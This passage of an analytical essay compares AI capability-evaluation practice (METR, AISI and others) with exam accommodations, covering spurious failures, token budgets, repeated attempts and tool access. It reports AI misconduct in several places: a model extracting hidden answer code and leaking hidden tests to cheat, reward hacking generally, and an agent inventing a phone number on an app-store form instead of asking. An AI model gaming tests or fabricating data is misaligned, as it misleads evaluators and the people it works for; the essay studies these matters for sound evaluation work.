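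The two tests agree because people usually need the access skills throughout a test, while the knowledge it targets varies from question to question. They disagree when people also need the target skill throughout. Every question on a reading test involves decoding print, so a recording would help with all of them, and by METR's logic an examiner could allow it. Similarly, advising an AI model to make a plan, check each result and change approach when stuck would help on almost any long task. But if the test is meant to show whether a model can manage a long project unsupervised, planning and checking are part of what it measures. METR accepts a reminder to check the answer carefully as a fix for a spurious failure. This makes sense if the score is meant to measure what somebody could get from the model, but it makes less sense if the score is meant to measure the model as supplied.

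Whether a hint counts as general also depends on how varied the tasks are. "Try the default passwords first" is a task-specific hint in a collection that mixes programming, research and security, but a general one in a collection made up entirely of break-ins. The narrower the collection, the more of its content an evaluator could move into the prompt. METR's definition of a spurious failure offers some protection, because a failure counts as spurious only if the fix would also work on almost any other set of tasks. To check this, evaluators with a narrow collection would have to try their hints on tasks outside it.

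METR's rules can also be stricter than Lovett's. An examiner who found an unreadable page in one student's booklet would replace it. When a browser tool fails to display an important part of one web page, METR concedes that this looks like a bug, but it still wants evaluators to treat the problem as underperformance by the agent if the repair would need special code for that page. Its reason is that such repairs can amount to fitting the agent to the test.

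### Where the comparison with accommodations breaks down

METR's score is supposed to show what a model could do after moderate further work, including some that the evaluators never carry out, whereas an accommodated exam is supposed to show what a student knows on the day. A school that scored students METR's way would report the mark a student could probably get after a week of tutoring. In a companion protocol, METR asks whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance on the test set. The evaluators must declare that they know of no easy way to improve it dramatically, but they needn't rule out that a team trying 100 different strategies would find one. They may also retrain the model, which Lovett would call an intervention.

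Schools also have no equivalent of counting a failed run as a success. No exam board gives full marks for a skipped question because the student could easily have been persuaded to answer it. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, succeeding three times, making real mistakes four times and refusing at the outset three times. Its success rate is 30% if the refusals count as failures and 60% if they count as successes. If the evaluators instead retrained the model to remove the refusals and reran those three attempts, they should expect about 3/7 of them to succeed, as in the attempts without a refusal, for an overall rate of about 43%. Counting refusals as successes therefore overstates this model's ability by about 17 percentage points, and counting them as failures understates it by about 13.

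Counting doubtful runs, such as refusals, in the model's favour is defensible in a screening test. METR intended the protocol as a conservative early warning, and a low score is more reassuring under this rule. But the rule would distort a comparison between two models, since the one that refused more often would get more credit for work it didn't do. Rerunning the task avoids this problem but takes more effort.

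METR also suggests testing the whole procedure on a reference model whose abilities evaluators already know, or on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the elicitation works, locking the model should make no difference to its final score. This resembles the comparison with outside evidence that the National Research Council wanted for accommodations, but it is easier to arrange because researchers can build a model with a known hidden ability and can't do the same with a student.

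### Memorised answers and other undeserved successes

METR's main protection against memorisation is to keep solutions out of the training data. If a model still seems to have memorised a task, METR asks for specific evidence before evaluators exclude the task, such as long stretches copied from an existing solution, or a high score from a model that shows little understanding of what it is doing. Doing unusually well on one task is not enough. Another sign is a working program written in one go on a task that should require repeated testing and debugging. That sign has become less reliable because AI agents now often write code this way, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

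Overfitting happens when evaluators tailor the prompts, tools or training so closely to the development tasks that the improvements don't carry over to other tasks. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set is a warning sign, especially if the model fails in different ways on the two. Overfitting may even lower the reported score, because only the test set counts. METR suggests also trying a less adjusted version of the agent to see whether it does better.

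A success can also be spurious, for example if a bug in the scoring accepts a wrong answer. METR's rules for dismissing successes are much stricter than those for failures, because METR was worried that a developer could game the evaluation by dismissing inconvenient successes. It recommends that evaluators change and rerun a task only if a clear bug makes it differ from its specification, or if people who try it again find it significantly easier than before. It also says that decisions about which runs to exclude or repeat should never lower the total score. These precautions suit cases where the main danger is a developer hiding what its model can do, but are less suited to models that find their own ways to raise the score.

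### Time horizons and cheating in 2026

METR now reports its results mainly as time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert takes, h is the time horizon and β controls how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. With h = 2 hours and β = 1, the model would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The time horizon is a measure of difficulty and doesn't say how long the model can work on its own. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

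The 2024 protocol used an earlier version of the horizon calculation, which shows how much the result depends on sorting failures correctly. METR grouped tasks into levels, each with tasks about four times as long as those in the level below, and added up the success rates to get a total, L. The horizon in hours was 4^L / 60. In one of the protocol's examples, the success rates on the first five levels are 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, so L is 3.34 and the horizon is 1.7 hours. If evaluators reclassified half of all the runs on the fifth level from failures to successes, L would rise by 0.5 and the horizon would double.

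The current procedure keeps parts of the 2024 guidelines. METR still uses a small development set to choose a scaffold and make changes that address "spurious failures". It then runs the model six times on each task in the larger test set. Software and staff look for reward hacks, which are runs where the model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Several people review the suspicious runs and decide how to score them.

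Many of the problems were in the tasks. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 others, usually because they had confusing descriptions, had scoring errors, or were too easy to reward-hack. A model could have gained or lost credit on these 55 tasks, almost a third of the original collection, for reasons unrelated to its ability. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more. This makes one of its old safeguards, comparing a new human attempt with the original, hard to use on the longest tasks, because most of them have no original attempt.

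Illegitimate successes seriously hindered METR's testing of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June. METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than it had with any public model tested on the same scaffold.

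METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. Counting the cheating runs as failures, which is its standard practice, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It had already warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

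Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes, without testing it, that the model could not have solved the task honestly, just as counting a refusal as a success assumes that the model could have solved it. It would be fairer to close the loophole and rerun the task. Better instructions might also help, since METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat. However, some of the cheating strategies broke a task's rules, so instructions alone may not be enough.

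Whether a cheating run should count also depends on what the test is meant to measure. Extracting a hidden answer on a software engineering test provides little evidence of engineering skill, so an evaluator could sensibly score the run as a failure. But if the test measures whether a model can break into computer systems, finding and exploiting a weakness in the test environment may be better evidence of that ability than completing the intended task, and the evaluator could sensibly record it as a finding.

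METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, presents METR's latest evaluations of public models. Some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful. Having people judge the work removes the automatic scorer that a model might exploit, but it can make failures harder to classify. A model might produce a useless design because it has poor judgement or because it didn't know which evaluations METR already had.

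### Help from people during a run

METR sorts a model's failures by how easily someone could fix them. The AI Security Institute's protocol for elicitation experiments, published in July 2025, instead ties elicitation to particular malicious actors. Under the Institute's approach, a refusal that only retraining can remove is a spurious failure if the actor could retrain the model, and a real one otherwise.

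Neither approach covers cases where a person has to step in halfway through a task. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for real-world tests, such as running a shop or publishing software. Evaluators may help with obstacles incidental to the capability under test, including CAPTCHAs and crashed infrastructure, as long as they record when, why and how they did so. This is close to Lovett's rule for accommodations, but adds the record so that readers can judge for themselves whether an obstacle was incidental.

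Kapoor and colleagues tried the rule by asking an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were much more interested in whether it could get through the submission process than in its programming. The agent succeeded with five interventions, four of which were due to Apple's policies or infrastructure problems. One of those four was a scaffold crash, which the researchers classified as an infrastructure failure, though they admit the classification was a judgement call.

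Kapoor and colleagues counted the fifth intervention against the agent, which had lost track of login credentials they had given it earlier and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing the credentials, and the agent then searched its memory and found another way in, using a stored access key. Kapoor and colleagues call this a problem of memory management rather than capability, since the agent could still log in once prompted. METR's guidelines suggest otherwise, because they list difficulty in using earlier information as a real failure, and the team member's suggestion was a task-specific hint. Keeping track of credentials is arguably part of the target skill on a ten-day task with nobody watching. Kapoor and colleagues report both the success and the avoidable intervention, so readers who disagree can at least count the run as a failure.

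The rules about help can affect the result. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help but that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. They feared that it would otherwise avoid asking even when it should. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for one. The researchers suspect that their instructions may have encouraged this. Apple approved the app anyway, and they discovered the invented number only when they read the logs.

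## Larger token budgets and repeated attempts

AI models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token budget limits how many tokens a model can use in one attempt, so raising it is the closest equivalent in AI evaluation to giving a student extra time. An exam board starts from a standard time limit and decides who may exceed it, but AI evaluators have no standard budget, so they mostly choose one they can afford, and often they don't publish it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined 61 published sources and found that 42 gave no token limit. Readers who don't know the budget can't tell whether a model that scored zero ran out of tokens or couldn't do the task.

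### What larger budgets add

McFadyen and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (AISI) compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They ran six models on five benchmarks covering software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They reused results from AISI's cyber tests for the other two.

They combined three changes. They raised the budget to between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, or up to 100 million on the cyber tests. They added context compaction, which replaces the earlier part of an attempt with a summary written by the model, so that the model can continue past the limit on how much text it can take in at once. They also let the model submit up to 999 answers instead of one, although a second model ended the attempt if three submissions in a row were equivalent.

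The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, from going beyond the largest budget that evaluators typically use. (HealthBench awards partial credit, so its gain is in points on its own scale.)

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
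| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains have margins of more than 10 points either way, and the one for FrontierMath comes from only 12 problems.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post, reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software engineering benchmarks, and The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* repeats that figure. The paper's smaller gains are consistent with this, because the post measures the gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens, while the paper starts from 7.3 and 16 million. Most of the improvement therefore happens within budgets that some evaluators already use. Others use less than a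 million tokens on these benchmarks, so their scores are probably much too low.

The small gain on HealthBench doesn't show that more work wouldn't help. When the models received no feedback on their answers, every HealthBench attempt ended because the model repeated its answers, not because it ran out of tokens. The same was true of 92% of attempts on SWE-Bench Pro. Like the many students who don't use the extra time they are granted, these models had a larger token budget but mostly did not work for longer.

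Newer models generally scored higher at the largest budgets on every benchmark except HealthBench, where release date made almost no difference. They also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on AISI's short cyber tasks, TerminalBench and FrontierMath, but this pattern was weak or absent on the other three benchmarks in the comparison. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* similarly reports that the largest useful budget has grown over time but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. The claim that newer models gain more from extra compute is therefore well supported only for some kinds of task. On those tasks, testing with a tight budget underestimates newer models' ability more than older models' and makes progress look slower than it is.

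### Cyber tasks that need tens of millions of tokens

In March 2026 AISI published results from a joint study with Irregular, a firm that runs its own cyber evaluations. Each organisation tested older and newer models on some of its private tasks with unusually large budgets of 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns (steps of the agent's work) at Irregular. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The 8% is a share of all the tasks in the study, so the share among the hardest was presumably higher.

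AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. A 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add a little over 5 points. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million would report that the model almost always fails. AISI could not say how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the scaffold, and the results cover only cyber tasks.

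A tight token budget mainly hurts performance on the longest tasks. AISI found that, across its cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the tokens a model needs rise almost in proportion to the time a human expert needs. A simulated attack on a company network called "The Last Ones" takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A single limit that allows a full attempt at short tasks therefore stops a model partway through the long ones.

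AISI nevertheless keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over time. It explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the limit makes results comparable between years, and that without it the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate their time horizons. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit, and all six on every attempt without it.

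Examiners sometimes set a strict time limit for the same reason, to spread out scores that would otherwise bunch at the top. This is fine if they accurately describe what the test measures, and AISI does say that its limit understates what models can do. But the limit also affects the trend. AISI later estimated that the time horizons of the best models over the past year had grown about 60% more steeply with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. For the newest models, the larger budget raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

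### Longer attempts, extra attempts and being told the answer is right

People often use "more computing" to describe three different changes to a test. In one, the model works for longer and submits a single answer, which is the closest of the three to extra time in an exam.

Evaluators can also let the model make several attempts and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. They use the answer key to find the successful attempt, so the model doesn't have to identify it. This is like letting a student hand in ten essays and receive the mark for the best one.

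Evaluators can also give the model oracle feedback, which means telling it after each submission whether the answer is correct. The model can then stop when it succeeds and try something different when it fails.

McFadyen and colleagues tested the models with and without oracle feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the success rate rose by 25.2 points from the first submission to the last when models received feedback, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by trying each option. The difference was much smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, 16.0 points against 12.7, and on the other three benchmarks feedback had no significant effect on whether models eventually succeeded.

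However, even without feedback, an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. The 9.3 points therefore depend partly on the evaluators' knowledge of which answer to credit. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and they fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Success rates on SWE-Bench Pro did not change, because models that found a correct answer kept it.

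The researchers also compared one long attempt with ten shorter attempts that together had the same token budget. Using ten attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. The gain was only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and 6 points on TerminalBench. These three benchmarks require a long series of connected steps, and splitting the budget helped only when each attempt still had enough tokens to make progress. Some of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten attempts than with one.

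The HealthBench gain may be partly due to chance in the grading. Another AI model graded the answers on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. When the researchers checked a sample with stronger models, they found that the grader had scored 17% of answers at least 0.2 too high. It scored answers too low about as often, so they argue that the errors cancel out. That is true of an average, but here one success in ten attempts was enough, so a single overestimate could produce a false success regardless of any underestimates on other attempts. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one large overestimate in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.83^10, or about 84%. The errors tended to fall on the same questions, which lowers this figure but doesn't remove the problem.

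### How a 5% chance becomes 64%

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt. The chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so it has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator who runs one attempt will therefore usually report a failure even though an attacker who runs 20 will usually get in. Even 20 failures in a row are weak evidence that a model can't break in, since a model with a 5% chance per attempt would produce them more than a third of the time.

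The 64% figure depends on the assumptions that someone can recognise the success and that every task is equally difficult for the model. The table shows how much the result changes without them.

| Circumstances | Chance of ending with a success |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% |
| 20 attempts, and a perfect check picks out any success | 64% |
| 20 attempts, and the check also accepts one failure in ten | 33% |
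| 20 attempts, and someone picks one at random | 5% |
| 20 attempts with a perfect check, but the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others | 5% |

The figure for the unreliable check comes from a formula by Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. If a is the chance that an attempt is correct and passes the check, and s is the chance that it passes at all, then the chance of ending with a correct answer after N attempts is

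(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is 0.05 and s is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145. The result can't rise above a/s, which is about 34%, however many attempts the model makes, because more attempts produce more wrong answers that pass as well as more correct ones.

Differences between tasks matter a great deal in practice, so *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) calculates the chance of success separately for each task and then takes the average. In Iyengar's example, a small language model solved mathematics problems 27% of the time. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten tries, but it solved only 61% because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

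Recognising a correct answer is often harder than producing one. Given enough attempts, the same model answered 98% of the problems correctly at least once, but its most common answer was right only about 43% of the time. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) therefore treats the share of problems with at least one correct attempt as an upper bound on the success rate unless an automatic check is available. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well agents organise scattered information, shows a smaller gap. Using the answer key to pick the best of three attempts raised the score by 4.5 points, while combining the attempts without the key changed it by at most half a point.

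The way an attempt is selected can determine whether repeated attempts raise or lower a score. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five inexpensive models on 100 programming tasks each. With one attempt per task, the models solved 419 of the 500. When each model wrote three programs and then chose one itself, the total fell to 376. Many of these failures occurred because the model returned no usable choice, and keeping the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437. Selecting the program that passed the most of the examples supplied with each task raised it to 453. The failure to return a choice is an access problem with a trivial fix, but using the examples also supplies part of the judgement that the model would otherwise have to provide.

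### When an attacker would know that an attempt had worked

McFadyen and colleagues consider oracle feedback most realistic where a check already exists outside the test, as it does for running code and formal proofs. Many cyber tasks meet that standard, because an attacker can try an exploit on a private copy of the target's software as often as necessary and see each time whether it works. If the test is meant to show what such an attacker could achieve, allowing repeated attempts with feedback is an accommodation, because it removes an artificial barrier.

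On a defended network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. If one failure in ten does, and the defenders then shut the attacker out, the chance of success over 20 attempts is again 33% instead of 64%, by the same calculation as for the unreliable check. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, though it plans to add some, so results from many attempts are for an easier target than most large companies. However, a criminal who doesn't care which company to rob can attack 20 different ones, and an alarm at one may not protect the rest.

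A novice who receives 20 sets of instructions for a biological or chemical weapon has no quick way to check which would work. The novice would have to try them, and each trial could take weeks, use up scarce materials and be dangerous. Scoring the model on the best of the 20 would then be a modification, because the novice also needs the model to select the right instructions. A trained biologist might be able to discard most of the bad ones by reading them, so the score would be less misleading for that actor.

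The harm from wrong answers can also outweigh the benefit of right ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that weaker models more often wrote programs that passed a limited set of tests but contained hidden mistakes. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for each mistake, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for a weak model with a high penalty it could be zero.

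### Whether speed and cost are part of the construct

The argument for leaving speed and cost out is that people who might misuse a model choose their own budgets, and large budgets are not very expensive. AISI's attempts at up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. At those rates, a $60 attempt would cost between 7 cents and $6.67 a year later. A developer that releases a model's weights can't withdraw them when prices fall, so the evaluation should cover budgets that only a few people can afford today.

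The argument for including speed and cost is that almost anything can succeed with unlimited attempts and a perfect check. A program that types random characters would eventually guess any password, but it would be odd to call this a hacking ability. Speed can also matter because defenders repair flaws, so an attack that takes a month may come too late. Cost matters because criminals can already hire people. A model that costs more than a human specialist for the same work gives them little they didn't already have.

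Charts of these results can make the cost look smaller than it is. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* discusses graphs on which each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the computing used by ten. A straight line on such a graph means that repeating the gain from one step takes ten times as much computing. In AISI's example, going from 30% to 55% would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens, if the trend continued. At $10 for 50 million tokens, each attempt would then cost about $250, which is a steep increase but not enough to deter many criminals.

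Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* offers a way to account for cost without setting the same limit for every task. A model may use more tokens because the task is bigger and would take a person longer too, or because it needs more computing relative to the cost of human work. Only the second makes the model less cost-effective compared with a person. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost of about $80 an attempt for "The Last Ones", or about $4 for each of the 20 hours an expert would need. A large budget on that task is therefore more like the standard time for a long exam than like extra time.

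An evaluator could cap spending on tokens for each task at the same share of what a human expert would charge for it. This would apply one standard to long and short tasks while still penalizing the model for wasteful spending. It wouldn't settle whether speed matters, which depends on how quickly the defenders in the threat model can respond.

### Reporting a curve instead of a single score

Evaluators can leave part of this decision to readers by reporting the score at every budget. A reader worried about petty criminals can look at the score for a few dollars, while one worried about foreign intelligence services can look at the scores for the largest budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores this way. Brown does too in a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, and also calls for companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic heavy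 use of computing.

The curve also shows whether the test stopped too early. McFadyen and colleagues measure its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log10(2)

A gain of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in the token budget counts as nearly flat. If a model scores 38% at 25 million tokens and 40% at 50 million, the slope is 2/log₁₀(2), or about 6.6 points per tenfold increase, so the 40% is only a lower bound. All ten models that took AISI's short cyber tasks were still improving by this measure at 50 million tokens. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that more tokens no longer let a model complete harder tasks. A flat curve is weaker evidence that a model has reached its limit if the model kept repeating itself or the scaffold cut it off.

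When a model's score keeps rising with its budget, no single score represents its full ability, so evaluators have to choose what to report. The score at a fixed budget makes models easy to compare but may hide large differences at larger budgets. The budget needed to reach a fixed score helps track how quickly an attack becomes affordable, but it is undefined for a model that never reaches that score. The slope of score against budget indicates how much more a determined actor might gain.

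Another option is to draw the same curve for human experts and report where the two cross. If a model achieves more than experts for any sum below $5,000 and less for any sum above it, then $5,000 is a fair summary of how far it can replace them. This stops working once the model is better at every price. Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which needs no human comparison. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, so a model that succeeds 5% of the time at $10 per attempt costs $200 per success. AISI found that as the budget grows, this cost falls at first, then rises once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong.

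A curve of scores against token budget also depends on how evaluators produce it. McFadyen and colleagues gave each attempt a large budget and recorded when it first succeeded, so the score at 1 million tokens counts successes by models that still had millions of tokens left. A model told it had only 1 million might have skipped some checks and finished sooner, just as a student paces a one-hour exam differently from the first hour of a three-hour one. Separate runs at each budget would avoid this problem but cost more.

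## Tool access, from calculators to code and web search

A larger token budget gives a model more time to do its own work, but a tool may do some of the work for it. Examiners face the same problem with calculators. A calculator does little harm on a test of mathematical reasoning, because the student still has to decide what to calculate, but it makes an arithmetic test worthless as a measure of the student's arithmetic.

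### Calculators

Suppose a student chooses the right method for a word problem 80% of the time and then gets the arithmetic right 70% of the time. The student's success rate is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A calculator raises it to about 0.8, the rate at which the student chooses the right method. On a plain multiplication problem, the calculator raises the student's success rate from 0.7 to nearly 1, but anyone who can use a calculator would do about as well.

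A testing programme can set a separate rule on tools for each part of a test. In 2004, according to the National Academies, NAEP did not permit calculators in the parts of its mathematics test that measured computation. Separate rules work only if each question tests either arithmetic or reasoning, and a question about the cost of carpeting a room tests both.

In a 2000 experiment, Fuchs and colleagues tested calculators along with extra time, reading aloud, transcription (someone else writes down the student's answers) and any accommodations teachers had selected. Students with learning disabilities gained more than other students on questions where they had to write their own answers. The National Academies list this as partial support for the strict version of the hypothesis about who should gain. The result covers the whole set of accommodations, so it doesn't show what the calculators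 did by themselves. Still, it is roughly what one would expect if weak arithmetic was a barrier, since written problems often take several steps and a slip in any of them can lose the mark.

Researchers were planning a more direct study for NAEP at the time. Students with and without disabilities would take the mathematics test with and without a calculator, and the researchers would compare gains on computation questions with gains on the rest. They would also check the scores against outside evidence, such as grades in mathematics courses. AI evaluators could easily copy the first part by letting a model run code and seeing whether it improves only on questions that need calculation.

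### Three things a tool can do for a model

A model needs some tools, such as a command line or a file viewer, to act at all. Without them it would fail many tests before it could show any skill, so they are usually accommodations if the test concerns what somebody could do with the model. METR applies the same reasoning to websites that block automated visitors, which it calls a bug in the task because the people who tried the task were not blocked. But if real websites would also block a criminal's agent, the obstacle belongs in the test.

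Other tools replace a minor skill, as when a model runs code instead of doing mental arithmetic. METR considers bad mental arithmetic a real failure when the model has no way to avoid it, but calls it a tradeoff when the model could have written a few lines of code and did the sum in its head anyway. The same wrong answer therefore reflects either weak arithmetic or poor judgement about tools, depending on whether the model could run code. METR also mentions models that look up facts they already know, or guess at facts they should have looked up. Giving a model a tool removes the need for one access skill but adds the need for another, deciding when to use the tool, so it can lower a score as well as raise it.

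A tool can also do the tested work itself. A search engine may return the answer to an exam question, or a specialised program may solve the whole task once someone enters the data. Providing such a tool is a modification, unless the test is meant to measure the model and the tool together.

The same tool can have all three effects. Running code lets a model act when the task is to repair a program, and does the arithmetic when the task is a physics problem. On a logic puzzle, it may do the work being tested, because a short program can try every combination until one fits. Evaluators therefore have to classify a tool separately for each test, and sometimes for each question.

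As with hints, evaluators can find out how much a tool contributes by giving it to a much weaker model. An even simpler check for a search engine is to paste in the question and see whether the answer appears among the first results.

### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions that require expert knowledge. Its creators wanted questions with clear, easily checked answers that nobody could find quickly on the internet, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. If they succeeded, a search engine can supply background facts but not the answers.

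Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reports results on the exam both with and without tools. The table combines figures from *Humanity’s Last Exam*, a web page that summarises its April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, and *claude fable 5 mythos 5*, a wiki page on its June system card. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks.)

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
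|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |

With tools, Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages and run code. It could also use up to 3 million tokens in total, with context compaction every 50,000. The gain of 7.9 points may therefore come partly from looking up facts, partly from doing calculations in code, and partly from working for longer, which also raised scores on this exam in AISI's experiments. To separate these effects, evaluators would have to add one tool at a time and keep the token budget the same.

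The tools also affect how the models compare. Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 9.2 points without tools but only 6.6 with them. It beat Mythos Preview by 2.2 points without tools and trailed it by 0.2 with them. On 2,500 questions, 0.2 points is 5 questions, which could easily be chance, and Anthropic may have changed its set-up between April and June. Even so, someone who saw only the scores with tools would think Mythos 5 was no better at the exam than Mythos Preview.

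Opus 4.8, the weakest of the three, gained the most. In human testing, this pattern would count in favour of an accommodation. But a search engine, like the dictionary in the spelling test, can supply some of the knowledge the exam is supposed to test, and the model with the least knowledge has the most to gain from it.

The exam's questions have also become easier to look up because some websites now discuss them. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked the sites it knew about, had another model review every transcript for signs of copying from such sites, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. This penalizes the model slightly too much, since it can answer more than half of the questions without looking anything up, but the difference is probably small. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered the model's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved detector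 found cheating on three more questions, or 0.12% of the exam. Copying could still matter if even the improved detector misses most of it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the exam under "agentic search". That label seems fair when the model has tools, because the exam then measures how well it finds and combines information. The score without tools is closer to what people probably imagine when they hear that a model has passed an exam for experts.

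Scores with tools are also hard to compare between developers. The highest score in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* in October 2026 was 70.0%, which Moonshot reported for its Kimi K3.1 Pro. The entry doesn't record which scaffold Moonshot used, so readers can't tell whether Kimi is a better model than Mythos 5 or just had better tools.

### When the real task includes tools

These comparisons treat the score without tools as the baseline and tools as an addition. Gui (2026), in *When the Target Domain Changes*, questions that assumption for English tests such as TOEFL and IELTS, which universities require of many foreign applicants.

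A university that uses these tests infers from an applicant's unaided performance that the applicant knows academic English, and from this that the applicant can communicate on a course taught in English. The second inference depends on the target domain, meaning the real situations that the test represents. Many students now read, translate, draft and revise with AI. If that is how they will communicate on the course, an essay written alone in an exam room covers only part of what they will do there.

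Gui calls this problem "AI-mediated construct drift". The abilities that people need in the target domain change, but the test and the usual interpretation of its scores stay the same. Standard statistical checks can miss this. Examiners may still agree on the marks, and the scores may still correlate with other language tests, because those tests are based on the same outdated assumption.

Gui would keep the unaided tests, since students who know little English can't judge whether an AI summary is accurate. But universities should treat the scores only as evidence of "unaided academic English proficiency". Claims about communication with AI would need a separate test, where every candidate has the same assistant, with the same limits, and the software logs what they ask it. In Gui's example, candidates write an argument based on two academic texts. The assistant can explain words, summarise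 single paragraphs and point out incoherent passages, but it can't write the argument. Candidates also receive an AI-generated summary with two planted errors, which they must find and correct.

The argument is conceptual, and Gui presents no new data. How far the target domain has changed depends on how students in different subjects use AI, which Gui says researchers still have to study. Gui also raises a problem of fairness. Native speakers don't usually have to take these tests, so adding skills such as checking sources and spotting invented facts would require foreign students to demonstrate skills that all students need.

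Gui's argument seems stronger when applied to dangerous capabilities. A university can ban AI from its courses, but nobody can make a criminal use a model without a search engine or a command line. Drift can happen here too, because after a developer releases a model's weights, the model stays the same while the tools people connect to it improve. A score measured with tools from two years ago may therefore be too low today, even if it was accurate at the time.

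### What a score with tools can hide

Letting people use tools makes it harder to say whose ability a score reflects. Gui accepts that a test with an AI assistant would not measure language ability alone, because candidates would also differ in how well they know the tool, word their requests and judge its output. In AI evaluation the problem can be worse, since a tool may succeed with hardly any help from the model. Take two imaginary tests:

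| What the evaluator tries | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| The model without tools | 10% | 10% |
| The tools with an unskilled user and no model | 45% | 0% |
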